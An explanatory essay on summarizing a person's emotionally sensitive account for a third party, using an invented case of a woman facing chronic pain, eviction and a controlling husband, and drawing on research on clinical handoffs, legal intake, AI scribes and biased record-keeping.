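# How AI should summarize a person's emotionally sensitive account for a third party

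## What it means to summarize someone's story for someone else

Summarizing a personal account for a third party means condensing what someone has said or written about their own situation so that another person can act on it. Nurses do this when they brief a doctor about a patient, and legal clinics do it when they record a new client's problem. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write a growing number of these summaries. The accounts often concern illness, legal trouble or a relationship, and the reader may never see the original.

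Here is an invented account, of the kind a woman might type into a chatbot late one evening:

> I've had pain low in my pelvis for about three years, and last month I fainted at work. Two doctors told me it was stress. I felt stupid for asking, so I stopped going. My husband keeps my bank card and goes through my phone at night. He says I'm bad with money, and maybe I am. He told me the rent was paid. It wasn't, and the eviction hearing is in nine days. I still lay the table every evening as if nothing is wrong. Some nights I don't see the point. Please don't let him find out I wrote this. I just want someone to believe me about the pain, and I don't want to lose the apartment.

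She is the speaker, a term that here includes people who write. The recipient is whoever reads the summary and acts on it. The other party is her husband, who appears in the account and is not there to answer.

A summary that serves a legal aid caseworker well could be nearly useless to a clinic nurse. The nurse has to decide how soon a doctor should see the woman. The caseworker, who helps people too poor to pay a lawyer, would look for the hearing date and the reason the rent went unpaid. If the woman had posted her text on a support forum, a moderator would have to decide whether the post can stay up and whether she is in danger tonight.

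### The kinds of content in an account

The account is short, but it mixes several kinds of material that call for different handling.

| Kind of content | In the woman's account |
|---|---|
| Events | She fainted at work; a court will hear the eviction case in nine days |
| Symptoms | Pelvic pain for about three years; the fainting |
| Stated feelings | "I felt stupid for asking" |
| Implied feelings | "I still lay the table every evening as if nothing is wrong" |
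| Hedges | "about three years"; "maybe I am" |
| Wishes | That someone believe her, that she keep the apartment, that her husband not find out |
| Claims about the other party | He keeps her card, goes through her phone, and told her the rent was paid |
| Signs of danger | "Some nights I don't see the point"; his control of her money and phone |

The kinds overlap, and most of the hard decisions arise where they do. "He told me the rent was paid" is stated as plainly as "I fainted at work", but it is also a claim about a man who might tell it differently. Writers usually handle such claims with attribution, which is wording such as "she says" that shows who made the claim. The sentence about the nights reports a state of mind and may also be a sign of suicidal thinking. It could equally mean that she sees no point in arguing with her husband or going back to the doctors, and the words alone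 do not show which.

A summarizer may be tempted to state feelings that an account only implies. The laid table could reflect fear, habit or affection, so "she is afraid of her husband" would give the recipient a conclusion the woman never wrote, however likely it looks given her plea for secrecy. Hedges are also easy to lose. Dropping "about" from "about three years" changes little, but dropping "maybe" from "maybe I am" turns a doubt her husband planted into a confession.

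A summary can also leave out a person's wishes simply because the form has no box for them. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes tools that English social services are trying out, which record an assessment meeting, transcribe it and summarize it into a standardized template. One of the woman's wishes is that her husband not find out, and anyone who contacts her needs to know that before calling.

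### Preserve, soften, flag or omit

A human or machine summarizer has four options for each item, and the sentence "Some nights I don't see the point" can illustrate all of them.

A summarizer can preserve, soften, flag or omit an item in the person's account. Preserving it means keeping its meaning, strength and uncertainty, though not necessarily its exact words, as in "She writes that some nights she does not see the point." Softening it means using milder wording, such as "She reports occasional low mood." Flagging it means asking the recipient to look at something, in a marked note separate from the summary's text: "Please check: the writer says that some nights she does not see the point. She mentions no plan, and nobody has asked her about one."

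A nurse who reads "occasional low mood" may ask the woman how she is sleeping, when the original sentence would have led the same nurse to ask about suicide. Yet the phrase is not exactly false, and plenty of professionals would write it. Softening other sentences does less damage. If "I felt stupid for asking" becomes "she felt discouraged", the summary is slightly less vivid, but the nurse will probably do the same thing. "She is suicidal" fits none of the four options, because it adds something the woman did not write.

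A summarizer can combine a flag with any of the other choices. It might keep the sentence about the nights and also flag it, or leave the husband out of a note to the nurse and flag that the woman needs a safe way for people to reach her. The choice also depends on who will read the summary. Anything written for the nurse should include the fainting, but a summary for the caseworker can omit it unless there is some doubt whether the woman can get through a morning in court.

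### Copying sentences and writing new ones

An extractive summarizer copies sentences from the account. The simplest kind scores each sentence for importance, selects the highest-scoring ones until it reaches a length limit, and prints them in their original order. For the caseworker it might return: "My husband keeps my bank card and goes through my phone at night. It wasn't, and the eviction hearing is in nine days." Every word is hers, but "It wasn't" now refers to nothing, because the sentence before it, "He told me the rent was paid," scored too low to be included. If the program had kept that sentence and dropped the one after it, the summary would have read smoothly but badly misled the caseworker.

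An abstractive summarizer writes new sentences. A language model receives the whole account together with an instruction, such as "summarize this for a legal aid caseworker", and produces fresh text a word or a piece of a word at a time, each choice depending on the account, the instruction and what it has already written. It can merge sentences, put events in order and turn "I" into "she":

> The client faces an eviction hearing in nine days over unpaid rent. She says her husband told her that he had paid it. He also holds her bank card and goes through her phone.

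The caseworker would prefer this version, but it changes a small detail. The woman wrote that her husband told her the rent was paid, not that he claimed to have paid it himself. The difference could matter at a hearing about who knew what, and nothing in the smoother sentence would prompt the caseworker to ask about it.

Summaries of either sort can fail by omission, which means leaving out something the recipient needed. Every summary leaves things out, so whether a missing detail counts as an omission depends on the reader. For example, a note to the caseworker might accurately report the hearing date and the unpaid rent but not mention that the woman's husband goes through her phone. If the caseworker then texts her about her appointment, her husband could read the text.

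Fabrication is a statement in the summary with no basis in the account. "Patient denies suicidal thoughts" would be a fabrication in the note to the nurse, because nobody asked about them in this case, though clinical notes often include such a line. Real tools have made the opposite mistake. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI and society, describes how social workers caught false reports of suicidal ideation in AI-written records. The slip can be as small as confusing "did" with "did not", which *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) lists among the inaccuracies that clinicians reported in earlier research.

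Framing is the impression that word choice, order and emphasis give, even where every fact is correct. Consider this note to the nurse:

> Patient stopped attending appointments after two doctors diagnosed stress. She claims to have had pelvic pain for about three years and concedes that she may be bad with money.

Each part of the summary is based on something the woman wrote, but a nurse who reads "claims" and "concedes" will expect a difficult patient, and the remark about money doesn't belong there at all. The version "She has had pelvic pain for about three years and fainted last month; two doctors put it down to stress, and she has not been back" uses much the same facts and describes someone the health service has let down. Framing can also follow a pattern across many summaries. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Gemma, a Google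 language model, downplayed women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when researchers had it generate and summarize case notes.

A checker would find each of the three faults differently. Comparing the summary with the account line by line will catch a fabrication, because nothing in the account will match it. To find an omission, the checker has to start from the account and look for what the summary left out. A fault in framing can pass both checks. Similarly, Parker says that social workers may find low-level, persistent gender bias harder to spot than content that is plainly wrong.

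### Where AI does this work now

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation, transcribes it and turns it into notes or letters. Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) in the UK in September and October 2025. They found that 40% were using a scribe and another 23% had used one previously. Current users ran it in an average of 60% of their consultations. The doctor who first reads such a note was in the room and can correct it from memory, but other people may read it later. Among the current users who described what they did with their scribe, 28% mentioned letters, referrals or other messages to patients and hospitals.

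The true share may well have been lower. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports another UK survey, from August 2025, in which only 14% of 1,003 GPs were using a scribe. The few weeks between the surveys cannot account for a gap that large. Derksen and colleagues recruited their sample through a market research company, and it was younger and more male than the profession, but reweighting it to match the English workforce by sex and role raised the figure slightly, to 43%. A likelier explanation is that their survey attracted doctors who already favored scribes, as a patient representative who reviewed it had worried it would. It is safest to say that between one in seven and two in five UK GPs were using the software in the autumn of 2025. Use has probably grown since then. A further 39% in the August survey intended to start soon, and *GPs' AI scribe use doubles in one year* (Wisbey, 2025)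 reports that the share in reader polls of Australian GPs rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025.

Figures for social work are higher but cover more than writing. Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice*, surveyed 1,179 social workers in the United States between October 2025 and February 2026 and found that 63.5% had used AI in their current role, including for research and data analysis. The uses closest to summarizing a client for someone else were correspondence and reporting, at 32.5%, and clinical documentation, at 29.1%. More respondents used ChatGPT or another OpenAI product (44.7%) than software made for human services (11.9%), so many of these texts probably come from general-purpose tools not designed for case records.

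In Britain, 30% of the 861 practitioners who answered a poll in Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds* used AI tools in their daily work, up from 21% in a similar poll a year earlier. According to Parker, 85 local authorities there were using one particular transcription tool in 2025. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* (2026) discusses a tool that transcribes probation officers' meetings in England and Wales. In *Asylum*, the minister Alex Norris (2026) told Parliament that a Home Office tool for summarizing asylum interview transcripts had gone into operation on April 27, 2026. Campaigners at the Open Rights Group object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that this tool writes new text and can therefore filter or omit facts.

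People also condense their own stories before they see a professional. *The Labor of Storytelling* (Goel, Mott and Ford, 2026) describes how people with chronic illnesses use AI to draft messages to clinicians and prepare for appointments. It is unclear how common this is, because the large surveys cover health-related chatbot use in general. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that in June 2026, 34% of US adults said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 18% did so for information they were uncomfortable talking about. The health research organization KFF found in early 2026 that 13% of the public had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to a chatbot.

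A Gallup survey from late 2025 covers situations closer to that of the woman in the example. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese found that 59% of people who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days did so to research on their own before seeing a doctor, and 21% did so because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past.

People disagree about what a summarizer owes the woman and the person who will read about her. Some think it should pass on only what the recipient needs, so the nurse would learn about the pain and the fainting but perhaps not about the bank card. Others think it should keep as many of her own words as it can, because a paraphrase loses some of their meaning. Some worry more about the harm that language does once it is in a file, and want the summarizer to replace any wording that invites the reader to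 blame or doubt her. Others would show her the summary before it is sent and let her decide what stays in.

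## The case for passing on only what the recipient needs

Supporters of this view point out how little time the recipient has. A clinic nurse going through messages may have a minute or two for each one, and the woman's account takes most of a minute to read. The fainting is in the first sentence, but the line about the nights is near the end, after the bank card, the rent and the dinner table. An extra sentence takes the nurse only a few seconds to read, but it also makes the nurse more likely to overlook another sentence, which may be the one that should have changed what the nurse did.

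A summary should include a detail only if it could change what the recipient does. Both the nurse and the caseworker need to know that the husband goes through her phone, because either of them might call her. Neither needs to know about the laid table, however much it suggests about the marriage. Leaving out unneeded details also protects her privacy, since a clinic can't leak the story of the bank card if it never receives it. Steenhuis and Harvey (2026), in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, a study of legal intake software, note that European data protection law requires intake questions to be "adequate, relevant, and limited".

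### Why clinical handoffs fail

The best evidence for this view comes from hospitals, where clinicians hand off responsibility for patients at every change of shift. A typical teaching hospital may have more than 4,000 handoffs a day, according to *Inadequate hand-off communication* (2017), an alert from The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. The causes of failure it lists include missing or misleading information, lack of time, interruptions, thin staffing and no standard procedure. It also cites an estimate that communication failures of all kinds, including those in handoffs, contributed to 30% of US malpractice claims.

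The two people in a handoff often disagree about what matters. In *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs*, nurses who care for patients around the time of surgery described receiving briefings full of details they found irrelevant or could not understand. When handing patients over themselves, they saw little value in some of the questions their colleagues asked.

Senders also misjudge how much of their message gets through. In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) asked first-year doctors coming off a shift to predict what their replacements would report as the important points about each patient. The doctors overestimated how well they had communicated, even though, according to Time, each pair had sat down together for 10 to 15 minutes.

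The missing information can be very short, such as a patient's code status, which records whether staff should try to resuscitate them if their heart stops. In *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution*, a survey of 687 trainee doctors at Stanford's hospital, handoffs failed to mention code status consistently about a third of the time for patients who were not to receive full resuscitation. A doctor who isn't told may try to revive someone who had refused resuscitation.

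### What SBAR and I-PASS ask for

Many hospitals now use fixed formats such as SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment, and recommendation or request. *Tool: SBAR*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), explains that the sender begins with their own name, the patient's age and gender, and a brief statement of the current problem. The background covers the relevant history, symptoms and test results. The sender then says what they think is wrong, what they want done and by when, and repeats the other person's answer back to check it.

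I-PASS is a longer format that doctors use when one takes over another's patients. The table follows AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS* and adds what the woman's account would supply. I-PASS is meant for patients already in care, but she is writing from home.

| Item | What the clinicians do | What the woman's account offers |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | The sender rates the patient stable, unstable or a "watcher" | No rating, only the pain and the fainting |
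| Patient summary | The sender gives the events so far, the treatment and the current assessment | Three years of pain, a faint last month, two doctors who said it was stress |
| Action list | The sender lists tasks, each with a time and an owner | No tasks, though she wants someone to believe her about the pain |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | The sender says what might happen and what to do then | Her husband may see any message |
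| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver sums up what they heard, asks questions and restates the tasks | Nothing, unless somebody talks to her |

The first and last rows cause trouble for an AI summarizer. A model that fills in "stable" has made a clinical judgment that neither the woman nor a doctor has made. The last row requires a conversation, which a summary sent to an inbox doesn't provide. The Joint Commission advises hospitals not to rely on electronic or paper handoffs alone, partly because the receiver needs a chance to ask questions.

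### The nine-hospital study of I-PASS

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) studied the I-PASS handoff format on the children's wards of nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital spent six months working as usual, six months introducing the format and six months using it. The first and last periods fell at the same time of year. Trainee doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, and senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback.

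A research nurse at each hospital looked for errors by reviewing records five days a week and gathering reports from staff. Two doctors who did not know which period an incident came from then decided whether it was an error and whether it had harmed the patient. Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm, meaning injury caused by an error in care, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handoffs took 2.4 minutes per patient before the change and 2.5 minutes after.

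The study compared each hospital with its own past, so anything else that improved in the meantime could explain part of the fall. Harm that nobody could have prevented stayed about level, at 3.0 and then 2.8 per 100 admissions, which suggests that the patients had not become easier to treat. But the research nurses knew which period they were in, and that may have affected what they found. Results also varied widely between hospitals. One hospital's error rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, while another's rose from 22.1 to 26.0, which could be chance. And because the hospitals introduced everything at once, nobody can separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

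Later evidence is weaker than the headline numbers. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of a decade of research, found only two randomized trials of I-PASS, and neither showed a significant effect on patient outcomes. A better handoff might barely affect many of those outcomes, such as length of stay, and the reviewers still had moderate confidence that I-PASS reduces errors. They had low confidence in SBAR. Most of the favorable results for I-PASS come from its developers, including a later study of 32 hospitals that found a 47% drop in adverse events linked to handoffs, according to AONL's *Hand-off tool reduces adverse events, study finds* (2022).

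This evidence supports using a fixed list more than it supports keeping the message short. After the training, doctors in the nine hospitals were more likely to include every item the researchers checked, so they passed on more of what mattered in about the same time. Starmer and colleagues did not test whether leaving out other information would help. Keebler, Lazzara, Patzer and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols*, pooled earlier studies and also found that standard formats increased the amount of information passed on. They cautioned that such handoffs can take longer and that omissions can persist.

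Including a field on a form doesn't guarantee that people will fill it in, either. In *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy*, emergency doctors stated how ill the patient was in only 8 of 110 recorded handoffs. After the hospital introduced a version of SBAR with a field for this, they did so in 16 of 110. Software could require an answer in every field, but a model may then make one up if the account doesn't contain it.

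### Triage at legal intake

Legal aid offices need a different set of facts. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) describes intake at the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino in California. Intake is the first interview, at which an office decides whether and how to take a case. Staff begin with eligibility, which depends on income, household size, immigration status, address and the type of problem. They work from scripts that can run to more than seven pages and must apply over 30 rules, some of which change whenever the funding does. The lab notes elsewhere that legal aid groups rarely publish such rules. Applicants are therefore unlikely to know which facts to put first.

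The office also needs to know about deadlines. A tenant with a hearing in nine days needs a lawyer this week, while one who has only had a warning notice may have longer. Then the office checks for conflicts of interest, because it can't represent the woman if it already represents her landlord. Her husband's name could raise a similar problem. Finally, the caseworker looks for the legal elements of a claim or defense, which are the facts a court must find to rule in her favor. In a housing case, the caseworker might ask when the notice arrived, whether the apartment was fit to live in, and whether the landlord changed the locks without a court order.

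People seldom tell their stories in that order. The woman begins with her pain and reaches the hearing in her seventh sentence. Steenhuis and Harvey recall that one of them, as a new lawyer, interviewed a client who swore that a voodoo doll was harming her. By asking more questions, the lawyer learned that a housemate was threatening the client with violence, and helped her get a restraining order. A faithful summary of the client's opening words would have given a caseworker nothing to act on.

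Researchers have begun to test whether language models can ask those questions. Steenhuis and Harvey studied FETCH, a program that sorts requests for legal help into categories and asks follow-up questions. They used another model to help generate 200 short requests, each missing one fact that could change the category. In 69% of cases, FETCH asked a question that would have brought out the missing fact. Adding the fact in those cases changed 18 categories from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong.

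The Stanford students who worked with the San Bernardino office built a chatbot that interviews tenants and writes a report for staff, with sections for the client's details, the problem and anything urgent. Early versions sometimes did not ask about court papers or a hearing date, so the students had to add instructions. In a later test on 16 invented cases, the chatbot agreed with human experts about eligibility roughly 90% of the time and never turned away anyone who qualified. Some staff thought its summaries could save them a few minutes per case. Sixteen invented cases are not enough to tell how it would do with real tenants, and Stanford Legal Design Lab said its more recent prototypes were not ready for the public as of summer 2026.

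### Two short summaries of the same account

Someone who accepts the argument from time and attention might send the nurse this:

> She has had pelvic pain for about three years, and she fainted at work last month. Two doctors told her it was stress, and she stopped going. She writes that some nights she does not see the point. She mentions no plan, and nobody has asked her about one. Her husband goes through her phone at night, and she does not want him to know she wrote. No one should text her or leave a message until she has named a safe way to reach her.

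The caseworker would get a different note:

> She has an eviction hearing in nine days and wants to stay in the apartment. The rent is unpaid, though she says her husband told her it was paid. He keeps her bank card. He also goes through her phone at night, and she does not want him to know she wrote. No one should text her or leave a message until she has named a safe way to reach her. We still need the names of her landlord and husband for the conflict check, her address, household size and income, immigration status, the amount owed, and any notice or court papers.

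The bank card is in the second note because it may help explain the unpaid rent and could affect whether the office counts her husband's income as hers. A real note should give the calendar date of the hearing, since "in nine days" becomes wrong if the note isn't read the same day. The list of missing facts would probably save the caseworker more time than anything else on the page, and shortening the original would not have produced it.

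### What fixed fields leave out

The nurse's note doesn't mention that the woman may lose her home in nine days or that her husband controls her money. If the nurse refers her for a scan, the appointment letter could go to an apartment she has already left, and she might be unable to pay for the bus. Both facts affect whether the medical plan will work, even though neither is medical. The caseworker's note omits the sentence about the nights, although the caseworker may be the only professional who speaks to her that week. Neither reader would notice what is missing, because a form looks complete when every field is filled in.

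Hospital formats can have the same weakness. The Joint Commission's minimum list for a handoff has ten items, including allergies, medications and dated laboratory tests, and none of them is about home or family. Yet in the alert's own example of a failed handoff, a wounded soldier with a brain injury arrives at a rehabilitation unit confused and agitated, and the admitting nurse doesn't know why he has a pain pump and a catheter, or why no relative has come with him.

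In legal intake, the weakest result in Steenhuis and Harvey's study was on domestic violence, where FETCH asked a question that would have revealed it in only 2 of 20 cases. In one test case, the applicant asks for advice about separating, and the missing fact is that the partner has cut off access to their bank account, which is close to the woman's own situation. The Stanford chatbot also had trouble with mixed problems. When a tenant faced eviction and had mold in the home, its summary concentrated on the eviction and did not highlight the possible mold claim. When another test user described an eviction and a dispute with a partner, the chatbot asked about both and the interview lost focus. The soldier is an illustration and the legal clients were invented, so these examples show how context gets lost but not how often the loss leads to a bad decision.

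Supporters of short summaries can reply that the format only needs another field. Some clinical formats already have one. The Joint Commission lists a handoff format that includes social history, for patients going from surgery to intensive care, and another that covers obstacles to sending the patient home, for psychiatric emergencies. AHRQ describes SBAR as a menu teams can choose from, and hospitals have adapted I-PASS for palliative care and for briefing families. Steenhuis and Harvey suggest adding dedicated screening questions in areas such as family law. The Stanford chatbot had a rule that if a client mentioned domestic violence, it should check that they were safe and ask whether they needed emergency help.

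The reply works where somebody has foreseen the problem. Adding a field for everything that might matter would bring back the long document the format was supposed to replace. The wording of a field also matters. The woman never uses the word "abuse" and half believes that she is bad with money, so a box marked "domestic violence: yes or no" would make the summarizer decide something she has not said. A field for who controls her money and her phone could be filled in from what she wrote.

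The Stanford chatbot ended its interview by asking whether there was anything else the client wanted the office to know, to catch whatever its designers had not foreseen. The woman might well have answered that she wanted someone to believe her about the pain. Neither of the short notes includes that, and a nurse who had read it might hesitate to tell her a third time that it was stress.

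## The case for keeping the person's own words and meaning

People who want to keep the woman's own words think the most important thing missing from the short notes is her wish to be believed. They can accept a short summary, but they object to a summarizer that restates her account in the recipient's terms and leaves out whatever doesn't fit those terms.

### The voice of medicine and the voice of the lifeworld

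The social psychologist Elliot Mishler made the best-known version of this argument in *The Discourse of Medicine* (1984), which analyzed recorded interviews between doctors and patients. Mishler distinguished two "voices". *Clinical communication in inflammatory bowel disease* explains that people using the voice of medicine rely on the profession's technical and scientific assumptions, while people using the voice of the lifeworld talk as they do in everyday life. A doctor using the voice of medicine might ask the woman how long she was unconscious, while one using the voice of the lifeworld might ask what happened at work afterwards. Mishler argued that patients' stories lose their context and meaning when doctors keep returning the conversation to medicine.

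*Giving voice to the lifeworld* (Barry, Stevenson and colleagues, 2001) examined this claim in 35 general practice cases in the UK, using transcripts and interviews with patients and doctors. Purely medical talk worked for simple, acute physical problems. Outcomes were poorest when patients talked about their lives and the doctor ignored this or cut them off, which happened with chronic physical complaints. Three years of pelvic pain is one such complaint. But chronic complaints are hard to treat however the doctor talks, and we can't tell from 35 cases how much of the difference came from the conversation.

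*'Is it in your basic personality?'* analyzes diagnostic interviews in which clinicians turned patients' descriptions of particular situations into personality traits. An AI could do the same by summarizing "He says I'm bad with money, and maybe I am" as "poor money management," which leaves out that the husband said it.

A well-meaning go-between can also answer for the speaker. Cox and Li (2019), in *The medical consultation through the lenses of language and social interaction theory*, describe an emergency doctor in Brussels treating a man with a kidney stone through his companion, who was interpreting. When the doctor asked whether the pain had come on suddenly, the companion answered without asking the patient and explained that they lived together. The doctor replied that the patient "can have other feelings than you think" and told the companion to translate. An AI summarizer that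 writes "she is afraid of her husband" when she has not said so makes the same mistake, and it has less information about her than the companion had about the patient.

Rita Charon, a physician with a doctorate in English literature, proposed what Charon called narrative medicine, in which clinicians learn to read patients' stories closely. It depends on what Charon called narrative competence, which *Exploring perception and usage of narrative medicine by physician specialty* describes as the skill of taking in, interpreting and acting on other people's stories. In *The value and benefit of narrative medicine for psychiatric practice*, a psychiatrist describes using Charon's questions when listening to families, including how the narrator frames the story and what it leaves out.

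Read this way, the woman's account begins and ends with the pain. The sentence about the nights directly follows the one about laying the table "as if nothing is wrong", so she may mean she sees no point in keeping up appearances. A form that puts mood in one field and home life in another would hide that possibility from the nurse. Close reading has limits, though. *Exploring perception and usage of narrative medicine by physician specialty* mentions warnings that it is hard to learn and may distract doctors from other parts of care. *Dementia as a Critical Lens on the Role of Narrative* questions the strongest claims for it, such as Charon's suggestion that patients cannot convey what they are going through without narrative. Some accounts are more like lists than stories, and a summarizer shouldn't impose a plot on them.

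### How a true summary can make someone less believable

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* explains that a negative stereotype about a group can make its members seem less reliable as sources of information. *Medical misogyny* points out that this injustice can happen before the person speaks, when a hearer doesn't ask because they expect no credible answer.

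A summary can pass on such an injustice, or invite a new one, without a single false sentence:

> Two doctors have diagnosed stress. Patient reports pelvic pain of about three years' duration. She has since disengaged from care.

The summary presents the doctors' opinion as a finding and the pain as something she "reports". "Disengaged from care" is accurate, but without "I felt stupid for asking" it makes her sound careless. The summary also omits the fainting, which might have made the nurse doubt the doctors. Each choice is easy to defend on its own, but together they make a third doctor more likely to blame stress.

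Later readers may have no reason to question a record that changes the person's meaning. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples' experiences of suicidal ideation* describes a case in which a practitioner recast a patient's suicide attempt as "impulsive", although she disagreed. According to the article, such changes are likely to go unchallenged in the file and may shape how other practitioners see the patient.

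Fricker's definition requires prejudice. A summarizer that used "reports" for everyone's symptoms might do harm, but it would not single anyone out. Differences between groups are better evidence of prejudice. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, used language-processing software to search 13 million notes from a US health system for wording that undermined patients' credibility, such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian". Fewer than 1% of notes contained any. After adjustment for factors including age, insurance and mental illness, the odds of such wording were 29% higher in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. The researchers couldn't tell from the notes whether the doubt was reasonable in a particular case.

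Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when people lack the shared concepts to make an experience understood. The usual example is sexual harassment, which women suffered long before it had a name. If a summarizer simply copied the woman's words, a caseworker scanning for "abuse" or "control" would find neither. The summarizer could flag possible abuse or control, as long as the caseworker can see that the woman didn't use the term herself.

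### Can language models write patient-centered summaries?

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic and several British institutions have tried to define a summary that keeps more about the patient's life, and to see whether language models can write one. For *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* (2026), they interviewed ten patients and eight clinicians in Devon, England.

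The patients wanted summaries to cover their daily routines, the people who support them, recent losses and strains, their emotional state, and what matters to them in life and in their care. Older patients stressed independence, and some linked it to decisions such as refusing resuscitation or residential care. Younger patients talked more about trauma, relationships and work. Clinicians wanted much of the same information, including how well the patient normally functions and who can help at home. Most wanted it in brief, structured bullet points.

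Eight clinicians then used these findings to write reference summaries of 88 recorded consultations from an American trial, all with patients who had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The researchers used 16 of the consultations to refine a prompt and the other 72 to test five models that anyone can download: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

The models' summaries shared little wording with the clinicians'. ROUGE-L scores two texts from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, allowing other words in between. The best score was 0.206. On BERTScore, which compares meaning, the best score was 0.683. Both results came from Llama-3.1-8B with three worked examples in its prompt. Without examples, the best scores were only slightly lower, at 0.189 and 0.673. Low overlap doesn't by itself mean a summary is bad, because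 two good summaries can use different words.

Two reviewers compared the best model's summaries with the clinicians' without knowing which was which, on a scale from −5 (strongly favoring the clinicians) to +5 (strongly favoring the model). The two sets were close on completeness and fluency (−0.6 each), and the model was slightly more concise (+0.6). It did worse on correctness (−2.5), partly because it invented procedures and medications. The largest gap was in patient-centeredness (−4.0). Transcripts contained an average of 3.6 patient-centered items, and the model's summaries kept an average of 0.8. Of the 72 summaries, 35 kept none. A hospital that checked only whether its summaries were complete and readable might not notice that these items were missing.

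These models were small, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and might do much better. The researchers chose models they could run on their own machines because the recordings were confidential, and a clinic with similar rules couldn't simply switch to the strongest commercial system. The reviewers gave credit for including a patient's concerns however they were worded, so the results support keeping a person's meaning more strongly than keeping their exact words. The better evidence for keeping exact words comes from law.

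### What officers change when they write for a witness

In many countries, a police officer interviews a witness and writes a statement for the witness to sign. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) compares recordings of 15 such interviews in the UK, mostly about thefts, with the signed statements, detail by detail.

None of the 15 statements fully matched its interview. Overall, about two-thirds of the details agreed. The officers left out roughly 15%, distorted 6% and added 7% that the witness hadn't mentioned, although one statement contained over 40% of the additions. Most of the remaining details were facts the officer already knew, such as an address. The worst statement omitted more than half of what the witness had said.

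Some of the changes could matter in court. One officer changed "few of the lads" to "gang of youths". One witness had said "I didn't actually see any damage", but the officer left this out. Another witness couldn't hear what people were saying, but the officer wrote that the witness recalled the conversation. Officers also added that nothing had obstructed the witness's view. All 15 witnesses had signed their statements, but Milne and colleagues cite earlier research in which people failed to notice changes to their own.

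Milne and colleagues review another comparison, in which US investigators' reports of a practice interview omitted 68% of what the witness had told them. *Just to Jog My Memory* describes a study in which interviewers' notes misrepresented what children had said and often matched their answers with the wrong questions, an error that may be worse than leaving the answers out.

Milne and colleagues suggest that officers make these errors partly because they must listen, ask questions and remember all at once, and partly because they have an idea of what a good statement looks like. A language model working from a transcript doesn't have to remember the interview, but it may still tend to produce a tidy story.

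Once an error is on file, a lawyer can use it against the speaker as a prior inconsistent statement, an earlier statement that conflicts with their testimony in court. The lawyer reads it out and asks which version is true. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* notes that the record of a suspect's police interview may be used this way if the suspect's story changes at trial. The audio recording is the actual evidence, but in practice people rely on the transcript.

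Suppose the clinic's note said "patient admits she manages money poorly", and the woman later told a divorce court that her husband had controlled the money. If his lawyer obtained the note, she would have to explain away an admission she never made.

Keeping more of her words would prevent that contradiction but could create others, because honest people rarely tell a story the same way twice. The BMC Domestic Violence Program's *Documenting Clinical Evidence of Abuse* (2020), guidance for clinicians at Boston Medical Center, recommends "minimal, relevant details" when a patient reports violence. For sexual assault, it advises recording only clinical findings and care, so that the notes don't contradict what the survivor tells the police. A careful record for court may therefore include only a few accurate quotations.

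### Says, claims, alleges and denies

Attribution is a large part of the guidance on recording domestic violence. In *Documenting Domestic Violence* (2001), written for the US National Institute of Justice, Isaac and Enos recommend writing "patient states" or "patient reports", or using quotation marks. They object to "patient was kicked in abdomen" because it hides who is speaking. They also warn against "claims" and "alleges", which imply doubt, and against unsupported conclusions such as "patient is a battered woman".

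The source of a statement matters because courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court. US courts make exceptions, including for things people say during or soon after a shocking event while still agitated. Isaac and Enos report on a study of 86 women's medical records, in which only 28 of more than 800 statements met all the conditions for that exception. Most often, the notes didn't describe the patient's demeanor. A summarizer with only a typed message can't see demeanor and shouldn't guess at it by writing "tearful".

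The Boston guidance shows how to record a conflict between a patient's account and the physical evidence. If a patient says that she burned herself but the injury suggests otherwise, the clinician should avoid "denies" and "claims", describe the burn, and say that its severity and location appear inconsistent with her report. This keeps any doubt separate from her account and gives the reader a reason to weigh.

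Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, would remove even neutral attribution. They count "says" and "reports" as doubt language because such words let a clinician avoid endorsing what the patient said. They offer "She took all her medications" as a more neutral version of "She reports taking all her medications." By their definition, 71% of 54,936 hospital admission notes expressed doubt. "Denies" and "reports" each appeared in about 42% of the notes, and "claims" in only 0.3%.

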